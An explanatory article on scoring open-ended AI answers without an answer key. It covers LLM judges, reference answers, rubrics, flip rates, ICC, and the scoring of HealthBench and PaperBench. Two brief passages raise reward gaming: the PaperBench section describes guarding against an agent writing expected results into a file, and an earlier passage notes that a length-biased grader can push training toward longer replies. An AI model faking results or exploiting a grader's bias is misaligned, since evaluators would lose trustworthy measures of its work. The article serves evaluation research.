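# Grading open-ended AI answers without an answer key

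## What a grader does when there is no answer key

Grading open-ended AI answers means scoring what an AI system writes when there is no list of correct answers to check it against. A short program can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing the output with an answer key and counting the matches. Medical advice, research reports, essays and travel plans have no such key, but developers still want to know whether this year's model does better than last year's. So a person reads the answers, a program checks the few features it can, or a second AI model reads them and returns a score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named this last method "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, calls it the dominant method for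 evaluating open-ended text.

### Tasks, graders and labels

Much of the everyday vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A *trial* is one attempt at a task, and testers run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A *grader* is whatever assigns a score to an answer, and an AI model that does this is usually called a *judge*. The *score* is the grader's result, such as a pass or fail, a number from 1 to 10, or a count of points.

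In an invented example, a parent writes to an AI system at ten in the evening that their two-year-old has a temperature of 38.9 °C, is drinking a little and mostly wants to sleep, and asks what to do. Reply A, in five sentences, tells the parent to keep offering drinks, names two signs that would mean going to hospital at once, and suggests ringing the doctor in the morning if the fever persists. Reply B fills a page, explaining what a fever is, giving a table of medicine doses by body weight, listing nine warning signs, and telling the parent to phone a nurse line tonight. The task is the parent's message plus some statement of what a good reply has to do. Each reply comes from one trial, and there is no answer key to show which is better.

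Anthropic sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human ones. Code-based graders match strings, run tests on software or check the state of a database. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can penalize good answers written in a form the programmer did not expect. Anthropic describes one that penalized "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". A program could count the words in the fever replies or search them for "doctor", but those checks would miss nearly everything the parent cares about.

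A judge can grade free text by working through a list of criteria, comparing two replies, or comparing a reply with a known good one. But its scores vary between runs, it costs more than a script, and somebody has to check it against human graders before relying on it. Human graders may be experts, crowd workers or ordinary users. Anthropic says they offer "gold standard quality" but are slow and expensive. It advises using code where possible, judges where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

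Human grades vary in quality, though. A paediatrician and a layperson would both count as human graders of the fever replies. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers under time pressure cannot reliably check an intricate proof or a piece of code, and may favour the answer that is longer or merely sounds right.

Even without an answer key, graders usually have a reference answer or a rubric to work from. A *reference answer* is a known good answer that the grader sees next to the one it is scoring. For the fever question, it might be a paediatrician's reply. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, such as "names the signs that call for urgent care" or "fits on a phone screen", often with points attached. An answer that meets some of the criteria can earn *partial credit*, a score between complete failure and complete success.

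A *gold label* is a score or verdict, such as "7 out of 10" or "B is better", that people accept as correct and use to check a grader. A team can easily have a reference answer without a gold label, or the reverse. For instance, it may have the paediatrician's reply but not know what mark Reply A deserves. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators usually make and use these labels. Several human graders rate each item, and the evaluators merge the ratings into one label. They then count how often the judge agrees with it. If they merge by majority and three of five doctors favour a reply, the label records that choice and omits the other two doctors' ratings.

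### Three ways to lack a key

People say "no answer key" of situations that have little in common.

Suppose a mathematician gives a grader a new proof that nobody has published or checked. Whether the proof is valid is a matter of fact, but the grader doesn't know the answer. A specialist could work it out with a free month, and a reference answer could also supply it. Until then the grader has to rely on its own mathematics, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't know the correct answer will grade badly for that reason. Researchers can reproduce this situation by taking questions that have an answer key, withholding the key from the grader, and checking its verdicts against the key.

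Thousands of different travel plans could satisfy a request for three days in Lisbon with a small child and a small budget. Some plans would still be clearly bad, such as one that sends the family to a museum on its closing day, but a reference plan shows only one of the many good ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness of scoring by similarity to reference answers on open-ended instructions to the difficulty of collecting references diverse enough to cover the valid outputs. Similarly, one of Anthropic's models "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the solution the test's designers had in mind.

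*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this situation to the request "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. It uses such questions to test whether a grader scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. A grader may score "red" slightly above "green", but that difference should be much smaller than the difference between either of them and "brown".

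Two well-read critics can disagree about a poem without either being mistaken, because one prizes plainness and the other doesn't. More information may not bring them to agree. Guerdan and colleagues call rating tasks like this *indeterminate*, meaning that more than one rating is correct. They trace the disagreement to ambiguous items, ambiguous criteria and principled differences among raters. For example, readers may disagree about whether length makes an answer more or less helpful, and a remark that is toxic in one culture may be harmless in another. Many of the items in such tasks may therefore have no gold label.

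Anthropic's guide is stricter about ambiguity. It defines a good task as one where two domain experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and it says a task that falls short needs refinement. This is sound advice for a company testing a refund bot, but probably not for the poem. A tester could get all critics to agree by narrowing the task to whether the poem has fourteen lines, rhymes and mentions the sea, but the result would no longer measure whether the poem is any good. The guide acknowledges a similar difficulty with research reports, where experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and where a market scan and a scientific report need different standards.

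The fever replies raise all three kinds of question, and a single score for Reply B mixes them together. The doses in Reply B are right or wrong. The advice to keep offering drinks could take many equally good forms. Two careful doctors could disagree about whether to tell a tired parent to call at ten at night or let everyone sleep.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

A *pointwise score* is a score for one answer on its own. The judge gets the parent's message and Reply A and returns, say, a number from 1 to 10. It scores Reply B separately. A *pairwise verdict* is a decision that one of two answers is better or that they tie. The judge gets both replies together.

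Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring each answer separately. The number of possible pairings grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scores avoid that growth, but they may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. Test designers often reduce the number of pairings by comparing every system with one fixed opponent, the *baseline*.

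More goes into a verdict than the two answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, writes a single act of pairwise grading as a mapping

$$(q, r_A, r_B, p, \theta) \rightarrow y \in \{A, B, \text{tie}\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two answers, $p$ is the wording of the judge's instructions, and $\theta$ stands for the settings: which model does the judging, which answer comes first, and the temperature, a number that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. (Yagubyan calls this a "trial", which collides with Anthropic's use of the word for an attempt at the task. "Grading run" keeps the two apart.) The mapping is random. Hold all five inputs fixed, run it again, and the verdict can change. A grader that can give different scores to the same answer under the same instructions is a *stochastic grader*.

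The *flip rate* measures how unsteady such a grader is. Run the same comparison $N$ times and count the verdicts for each outcome. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

If a judge compares the same pair of answers ten times and returns A seven times, B twice and a tie once, its flip rate on that pair is 30%, because three of the ten verdicts differ from the most common one. A rate of zero means the verdict was the same every time. The rate can't exceed 50%, equivalent to a coin toss, if the judge never returns ties, or two-thirds if it does.

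Ayyagari defines flip rate differently, as the share of *pairs of runs* that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and in the example just given 23 of them disagree, so the same ten verdicts give a flip rate of 51%. When the split is nine against one, the two definitions give 10% and 20%. A reader who compares flip rates from two papers without checking the definition can easily conclude that one judge is twice as inconsistent as another when the two behave identically.

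### The misadjusted scale and the shaky scale

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilos uses two bathroom scales. One is misadjusted and shows 73 every time. The other is shaky and shows 68, 73, 70 and 69 in four weighings. The average of a hundred weighings on the shaky scale will be close to 70 kilos, but on the misadjusted scale it will still be 73.

The misadjusted scale has a *bias*, an error that goes in the same direction each time and does not average out. The shaky scale has *noise*, random error that does. In symbols, a reading is

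$$X = T + b + e$$

with $T$ the true value, $b$ the bias and $e$ a noise term whose average is zero. Repetition shrinks the effect of $e$ and leaves $b$ exactly where it was.

A judge that adds a point for length is biased, and it would give the longer Reply B that extra point in every run. A judge is inconsistent if it picks one reply now and the other a minute later. A judge can be both, but the flip rate measures only inconsistency. For example, a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first has a flip rate of zero if the tester never changes the order.

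A bias does less harm when it affects all answers equally. A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but a bias that affects only some answers, such as a bonus for length, can put a worse answer above a better one.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same answers agree, whether they come from one judge run twice or two doctors working separately. *Validity* is how well the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The misadjusted scale is reliable but not valid. The shaky scale is unreliable, which also limits its validity because chance affects each reading. A third scale might work perfectly and still be a poor measure of fitness. Similarly, a judge might consistently and accurately measure how medical a reply sounds when the tester wanted to know whether it would help the parent.

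The comparison with scales doesn't fit the poem well. Where competent people disagree on principle, there is no single $T$, so the spread between their scores is not all error. Even if each grader applies their own standard accurately, the average of their scores measures neither standard.

### Test sets, and what people do with the scores

A handful of test sets turn up again and again in research on graders. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard put questions to AI systems and use a judge to score the replies:

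- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, roleplay and maths.
- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its result is a win rate against a fixed baseline model, which Dubois and colleagues correct for the length of the answers.
- Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), compares answers with a baseline's on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots.

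JudgeBench and RewardBench test the graders themselves, so they need gold labels:

- JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, one objectively correct and the other not.
- RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt; Malik and colleagues built its successor, RewardBench 2, mostly around one right answer and three wrong ones.

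JudgeBench takes its labels from questions that already had an answer key, and RewardBench aims to use pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A high score on either is decent evidence about how a grader would handle the unpublished proof, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle the poem.

Scores have two main uses: reporting how good a model is, in a leaderboard rank or a table in a paper, and training the model. In training, the score is the *reward*, the signal that reinforcement learning uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The grader in that role is often a *reward model*, which Lambert and colleagues describe as a copy of the language model that developers train on people's preferences to predict which of two texts people would favour. Tan and colleagues mention a third use, in which a system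 drafts several answers and a grader picks the one to send.

The same fault has different consequences in a leaderboard and in training. If a judge adds a point for length, a leaderboard ranks the system that wrote Reply B too high, but a reader who knows about the bias can discount it. In training, nobody corrects for it, and the next version of the model may simply write longer replies.

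## What changes when the judge has no reference answer

Suppose a quiz question asks when a town opened its first railway station. An AI system answers "1871", and the reference answer is "1874". A judge that reads both can reject the answer without knowing anything about the town. Without the reference answer, the judge has to know the year or work it out, because nothing about "1871" looks wrong.

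Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, distinguish two kinds of grader, which in simplified notation are

$$R(q, g, r) \quad \text{and} \quad R(q, r)$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ the answer and $g$ the reference. The first mostly compares two texts. The second has to include some way of solving the question.

Comparing an answer with a reference takes some judgement too. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tells its human graders to mark "December" wrong if the reference is "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail is true. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject a correct list because its items are in a different order, or a correct formula because it isn't simplified.

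In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately when given the reference answer. *From Calculation to Adjudication*, a study of judges on mathematical reasoning, found that harder problems are also harder to judge, and that judges tend to favour the stronger model's answer even when it is wrong.

### Taking the reference away

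Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference helps by keeping the answers fixed and changing only what the judge saw. They used 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. At least two people had checked these labels. The judge had to say whether an answer was correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

Eleven of the twelve models tested as judges became less accurate without the reference, by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, so its error rate rose from about one in 24 to more than one in five. The exception was a very small model that scored only around 44% even with the reference, and about the same without it.

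The reference made up for a large difference in model size. Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reached 81.1% with the reference, while the largest model in the same family, with 235 billion, reached 80.2% without it. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones can probably solve more of the questions themselves, which would make the reference less helpful. Yan and colleagues also left out proofs and open-ended prompts, so their result applies to questions that have a key the judge can't see and gives little evidence about grading travel plans or poems.

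Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found something similar when judges lacked a source document. They tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Chance performance is 0.5. The best score without the source was 0.587, lower than the worst score with it, which was 0.775.

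An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why a better judge doesn't help much. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Without the passages, the wrong reply looked like a careful refusal to guess.

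In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages. They first checked each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where the reference answer appeared in the prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, though that maximum doesn't show how large the effect typically is. Human graders who checked a subset generally agreed with the changes. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

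A judge without a reference answer grades generously, perhaps because it deducts marks for the faults it finds, and it finds few in a fluent wrong answer when it lacks the correct one. Correct answers already score near the maximum, so most of the undeserved marks go to wrong answers, which narrows the gap between the two groups' scores.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied how this affects pointwise scores. They took 5,000 prompts from a public training set, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had twelve judges score the answers one at a time, without references. Three of the judges were models trained specifically for grading. Each judge used a 1-to-5 scale and a 1-to-10 scale, and scored every answer ten times.

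The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Two of the strongest judges gave even the *rejected* answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues explain this by saying that most answers look strong when a judge sees them in isolation. (The scores also varied from run to run.)

With so many scores near the top, many pairs tie. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often the answer GPT-4 preferred scored strictly higher than the other answer, and how often it scored at least as high. For Llama 3 70B on the five-point scale, the figures were 50.1% and 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs tied. For InternLM2.5 20B, 69% tied.

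Moving to a finer, ten-point scale reduced Llama's ties to about 27%, but the share of pairs it ranked in the opposite order to GPT-4 rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. Llama therefore disagreed with GPT-4 on some of the pairs it had tied on the coarser scale.

Girrbach and colleagues also tried to recover finer distinctions from inside the judge. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, including each number on the scale. Instead of keeping the one number the model writes, they averaged all of them:

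$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{10} n \, p(n)$$

where $p(n)$ is the probability of the score $n$. Suppose a judge puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 for one answer, and 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 for another. It will most often write 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. This method and a related one, which uses the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the answer is good, matched or improved on ordinary scoring, by up to five percentage points in average accuracy on comparisons. Neither method can separate two answers if the judge doesn't know which of them is wrong.

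Two things limit what the study can show about references. GPT-4's preferences are another model's judgments, so disagreeing with them is not always a mistake. Girrbach and colleagues also did not repeat the scoring with references, so it is unclear how much of the crowding comes from the lack of references and how much from the judges' tendency to give high scores.

### Taking the rubric and the official answer away in turn

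*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) comes closer to separating the causes. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from chemistry to Chinese. Two lower-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it responds), producing six answer sheets. The same six configurations then served as judges.

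Lin added two answer sheets whose correct scores were known, one blank and one containing the official answers. When the judges had all the grading material, they gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average. More expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper judges.

Lin then removed the scoring criteria for twelve of the questions but kept the official answer where one existed. In a further round, judges had neither. The judges regraded the same sheets once in each condition.

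Lin measured their agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance between answers, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance due to some judges being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means the judges are interchangeable, while 0 means the score depends on who graded the answer and not on what the writer wrote.

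| What the judge sees besides the question | ICC | Change in scores, as a share of full marks | Median spread between writers, compared with full material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

The criteria made almost no difference when the judges had the official answer. With neither the criteria nor the official answer, the judges' scores rose by about seven points out of 100 and they agreed much less. They even gave the official answers less than full marks, averaging 95.7%.

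The damage was greatest where the judge couldn't solve the question. On a mathematics question and a civics question that a judge can solve itself, the spread between writers stayed as wide as before. On questions where a judge can only check an answer against the key, the spread fell to between 30% and 36% of what it had been. Reasoning effort also began to matter. Without the key, Luna's scores differed from the consensus the judges had reached with full material by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

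Lin uses "rubric" to mean the criteria and the official answer together. If the word is taken in its ordinary sense, as a list of criteria, the paper's title is misleading, because nearly all the benefit came from the official answer. The phrase "not intelligence" also needs qualifying, because some of the smallest judges in Yan and colleagues' experiment graded badly even with the reference, and Lin acknowledges not having tested how small a judge can be.

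The evidence is also fairly thin. The comparison covers twelve questions, and the writers' scores differed enough to mean much on only five of them. No human graded the answers, so Lin can show that the judges agreed with one another and gave the official answers full marks, but not that a Taiwanese examiner would have given the same scores.

The ICC can be low when judges give most answers similar marks, even if they disagree no more than usual. On the six of the 24 questions whose examiners published no scoring criteria, the ICC was only 0.466, but the judges disagreed about as much in absolute terms as they did on the questions with more detailed criteria. The ICC was low because they gave nearly every answer the same mark, around 85% of the maximum. Those questions were mostly free-form writing, so the missing criteria may not explain the similar marks, but the result resembles the crowding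 that Girrbach and colleagues found.

### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

A judge with a bad reference can do worse than one with none, because it will confidently reject correct answers. So the existence of a reference isn't enough reason to give it to the judge, although the points above seem to favor doing so.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) looked at short factual questions, where references ought to work best. One question asked for the source and the end of a river, but its reference gave only the end. Feng and colleagues audited the reference lists for 52 questions and found that 11 of the lists were partly wrong.

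They then picked out 26 answers that human graders judged correct after checking the facts, but that a public dataset had marked incorrect because they didn't match its references. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them between 0.645 and 0.780. The sample is small and includes only correct answers that the references omitted, so it measures how badly such answers score, not how often they occur.

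For a larger sample, Feng and colleagues drew 998 new answers from the same dataset and had human graders check the facts behind 400 of them. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks incorrect are correct, and that about 4% of those it marks correct are wrong. In their earlier development data, a judge that graded against references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5. So judges tend to be too generous without a reference and too strict with an incomplete one.

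Their own grader, FactForm, uses the reference but doesn't treat it as the last word:

1. A model writes search queries from the question alone, without seeing the answer, and summarizes what it finds on Wikipedia in a short note.
2. If the answer matches a reference, the form gives it full marks, subject to a check for serious errors.
3. If it doesn't match, the grader consults the note.
4. If the answer differs from every reference and the note doesn't settle the matter, the grader falls back on the judge's own knowledge.

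The judge fills in a form, and a program computes 90% of the score from the entries. The other 10% is the judge's own estimate of whether the answer is correct.

Feng and colleagues measured *balanced error*, the average of a grader's mean score on wrong answers and its mean shortfall from full marks on correct ones. FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best conventional grader, a judge that was given the references and returned "correct" or "incorrect". But on answers that the dataset had marked correct, the conventional judge did better, with 0.192 against 0.244, and it cost about a quarter as much. Where the references are complete and up to date, comparing answers against them is hard to beat. FactForm also depends on Wikipedia having the facts, and nobody has shown that it works on long answers.

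A reference can also be wrong. Lee et al. (2026) tested whether a judge model follows a wrong reference by replacing the correct one with an incorrect name or other entity. When the substitute contradicted what the judge had learned in training, the judge's scores became unreliable.

It isn't obvious what the judge should have done. Suppose the reference for the railway station now gives "1902", and an AI system answers "1902". Under its instructions the judge should accept the answer, but if it knows the true year, it has good reason to reject it. In Lee's experiment the reference was deliberately wrong, but in ordinary use the judge's knowledge may be out of date, for example if a country has elected a new president since the model's training ended. If a judge follows the reference for some questions and its own memory for others, its score is hard to use because it measures neither agreement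 with the reference nor truth. FactForm at least sets the order in which its judge consults the reference and its memory.

In some tasks, the reference is correct but is only one of many good answers. Kumar and colleagues gave judges a news article and a summary to check, and gave some of them a correct reference summary as well. Having the article raised the judges' precision (the share of their complaints that point to a real error), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Judges given the reference summary without the article did no better than judges given neither, with a balanced accuracy of 0.552 against 0.565. A likely explanation is that two accurate summaries include different details, and a judge that compares them mistakes a difference for an error. The reference did help on questions with a single answer.

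Legal case solutions have a similar difficulty, since two sound analyses can use quite different words. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, still shows the judges a reference solution, but it also has them grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution itself, a restatement of the facts of the case, and the reference solution to a *different* case. The last is competent legal writing that doesn't answer the question, so a judge that rewards legal-sounding prose will give it a high score.

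### What a rubric can and cannot replace

A tester without a reference answer can still write a rubric, but how much it helps depends on what the criteria contain. For the parent with the feverish child, one criterion might be "gives a correct dose of medicine". The judge would then have to supply the correct dose itself, just as it would without a rubric. If the criterion states the right dose for the child's weight, the judge only has to compare the answer's dose with it, because the person who wrote the rubric has already answered that part of the question. A rubric made of such criteria is a reference answer split into parts, and it can go out of date or omit something in the same way.

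Criteria that contain no facts can reduce a judge's false alarms without helping it find more errors. Kumar and colleagues varied four inputs to a language-model judge, including the source text and a statement of the requirements. The source accounted for the whole gain in finding errors, raising the share the judge caught by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements produced the largest fall in false alarms, 3.59 fewer for each answer that contained no error. The judge complained less about things nobody had asked for, but it still missed errors it had no means of seeing. This result calls for some caution because their prediction for the four-input experiment failed, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested across the paper met the standard they had set in advance.

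A rubric is most useful for a task like planning a family's trip to Lisbon, where many different plans could be good. It can require the plan to stay within the budget and leave time for a nap without implying, as a single reference plan would, that every other plan is wrong. The judge also needs the museum's opening hours to catch a visit planned for a day when it is closed.

Nobody has shown that a more detailed rubric would do the same for writing quality. The most detailed rubric in Lin's study had 26 levels and applied to an essay with no official answer. The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another with or without the full rubric. Either the models write equally good essays or the judges can't tell them apart, and Lin says only human graders could settle which.

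## Partial credit and how rubric points become a score

A judge using a rubric makes several small decisions about an answer instead of one large one. A formula then combines those decisions into a score, and the choice of formula can determine which of two answers scores higher.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in both testing and training, classifies rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall mark. An analytic rubric has separate marks for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no criteria, so the judge decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, not how well. HealthBench and PaperBench, two OpenAI test sets, both use yes-or-no criteria but combine the verdicts differently.

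### Four ways to combine the verdicts

Let $m_i$ be 1 if an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. *All-or-nothing* scoring multiplies the verdicts:

$$S = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

When pass/fail scores for each criterion are multiplied, a single zero makes the total zero, so only an answer that meets every criterion gets any credit. This suits tasks where an almost correct result is useless, such as a bank transfer with the right amount but the wrong account number. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares AI systems on five medical benchmarks. One of them, PhysicianBench, counts a case as a success only if it passes every checkpoint.

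*Threshold* scoring gives no credit below some minimum. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives zero to any answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. The aim is presumably to keep vague answers from collecting a few easy points.

*Weighted* scoring gives each criterion a number of points, $w_i$, which can be negative for things an answer shouldn't do:

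$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The denominator includes only the positive points, so an answer that earns all of them and incurs no penalties scores 1. Strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another.

*Tree-structured* scoring sorts the criteria into branches, which can have branches of their own. It works upwards from the individual criteria, giving each parent the weighted average of its children's scores:

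$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c S_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the children. The score at the top of the tree is the answer's score.

All four methods can produce results on a scale from 0 to 100, which makes them easy to confuse. *InclusionMed* reports its five benchmarks on this scale, so a 40 may mean that a system earned 40% of the available points on average, or that it handled 40% of the cases without any failure. CHI-Bench, another benchmark in the comparison, runs each case three times and gives a third of the credit for each fully successful run, so a system can earn partial credit for a case but not for an individual run.

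### Scoring the two fever replies

Suppose a paediatrician writes a rubric for the parent of the feverish two-year-old:

- 5 points for telling the parent to keep offering drinks
- 3 points for naming signs that call for urgent care
- 2 points for giving medicine doses by body weight
- minus 4 points for putting off contact with a doctor or nurse until the morning

Reply A, the short one, mentions drinks and two warning signs, which earns 8 points. It also suggests waiting until the morning to call the doctor, so it loses 4 and ends with 4 out of 10. Reply B, the page-long one, lists warning signs and doses but doesn't mention drinks. It earns 5 out of 10 and avoids the penalty because it tells the parent to call a nurse line tonight.

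| Scoring rule | Reply A | Reply B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, with the penalty | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Weighted, without the penalty | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| One point per positive criterion, no penalty | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| At least two of the three positive criteria | Pass | Pass | Tie |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The replies and the judge's verdicts on each criterion are the same in every row. B leads if the penalty is more than 3 points, the replies tie at exactly 3, and A leads below that. Doctors who disagree about calling at ten at night could therefore set penalties that reverse the ranking. A perfectly accurate judge would not prevent this, because the paediatrician chose the penalty before the judge read the replies.

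### HealthBench: points for and against

OpenAI introduced HealthBench in 2025 to test AI systems on realistic medical conversations with patients and health professionals. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring method, which works roughly like this:

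1. The AI system under test replies to the last message in a conversation.
2. A judge decides, criterion by criterion, whether the reply meets the description. OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 for this and checked its verdicts against physicians'.
3. A program adds up the points for every criterion the reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10.
4. The program divides the sum by the total of the positive points.
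5. It averages the results over all the conversations.

A reply "meets" a negative criterion by doing the bad thing it describes. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric offers 10 points for telling the clinician to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids to support the blood pressure, and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the reply fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The reply mentioned fluids, gave no dose and never said to call for help:

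$$\frac{7 - 10}{10 + 7 + 8} = \frac{-3}{25} = -0.12$$

Scoring methods differ in whether a single conversation can keep a negative score. In Ravichandran and colleagues' version, the program raises any negative result to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the official formula, in which a conversation can keep its negative score and only the final average must lie between 0 and 1. *InclusionMed* describes the same order of steps for HealthBench Professional, which also adjusts each score for the length of the response.

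If a system scores −0.4 on one conversation and 0.8 on another, its average is 0.2 under the official formula. If the program raises the −0.4 to zero first, the average is 0.4. A system that is sometimes dangerous benefits most from this, because its negative scores no longer offset its positive ones. Ravichandran and colleagues compare the score of their company's medical assistant with published scores for other systems. The comparison is fair only if everyone handled negative scores the same way.

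*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, objects that people set HealthBench's weights without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. *GAPS* derives its own rubrics from clinical guidelines. These help establish whether advice is correct, but it is less clear how they could show that the advice deserves 5 points rather than 3. Someone still has to decide how much an omitted warning matters compared with an omitted dose.

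### PaperBench: a tree of requirements

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, tested whether AI agents, which can write and run code on their own, could reproduce the findings of 20 machine learning papers. An all-or-nothing score would have been uninformative because nearly every attempt would have failed, so the researchers worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each final requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves.

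An agent receives the paper and some clarifications, but not the rubric. It must write the code and a script that runs the experiments. The testers copy this submission to a fresh computer and run the script there, so the agent can't just write the expected results into a file. A judge then passes or fails each leaf of the rubric tree, and a program calculates weighted averages from the leaves up to the root.

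There are three types of leaf. A *code development* leaf requires code that appears to implement some part of the method correctly. An *execution* leaf requires a particular part of the experiment to have run. A *result match* leaf requires evidence that the outcome agrees with the paper's. Result match leaves alone would be enough to define a successful replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that an agent could get credit for partial progress.

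In an invented example, a paper has a main finding with weight 3 and a minor finding with weight 1. The main finding has a code leaf and an execution leaf with weight 1 each, and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent writes the code for the main finding and runs it but gets the wrong result, so that branch scores $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. It reproduces the minor finding completely. The submission's score is

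$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{3 + 1} = 0.625$$

A score of 62.5% sounds like a fairly successful replication, but the agent did not reproduce the main finding.

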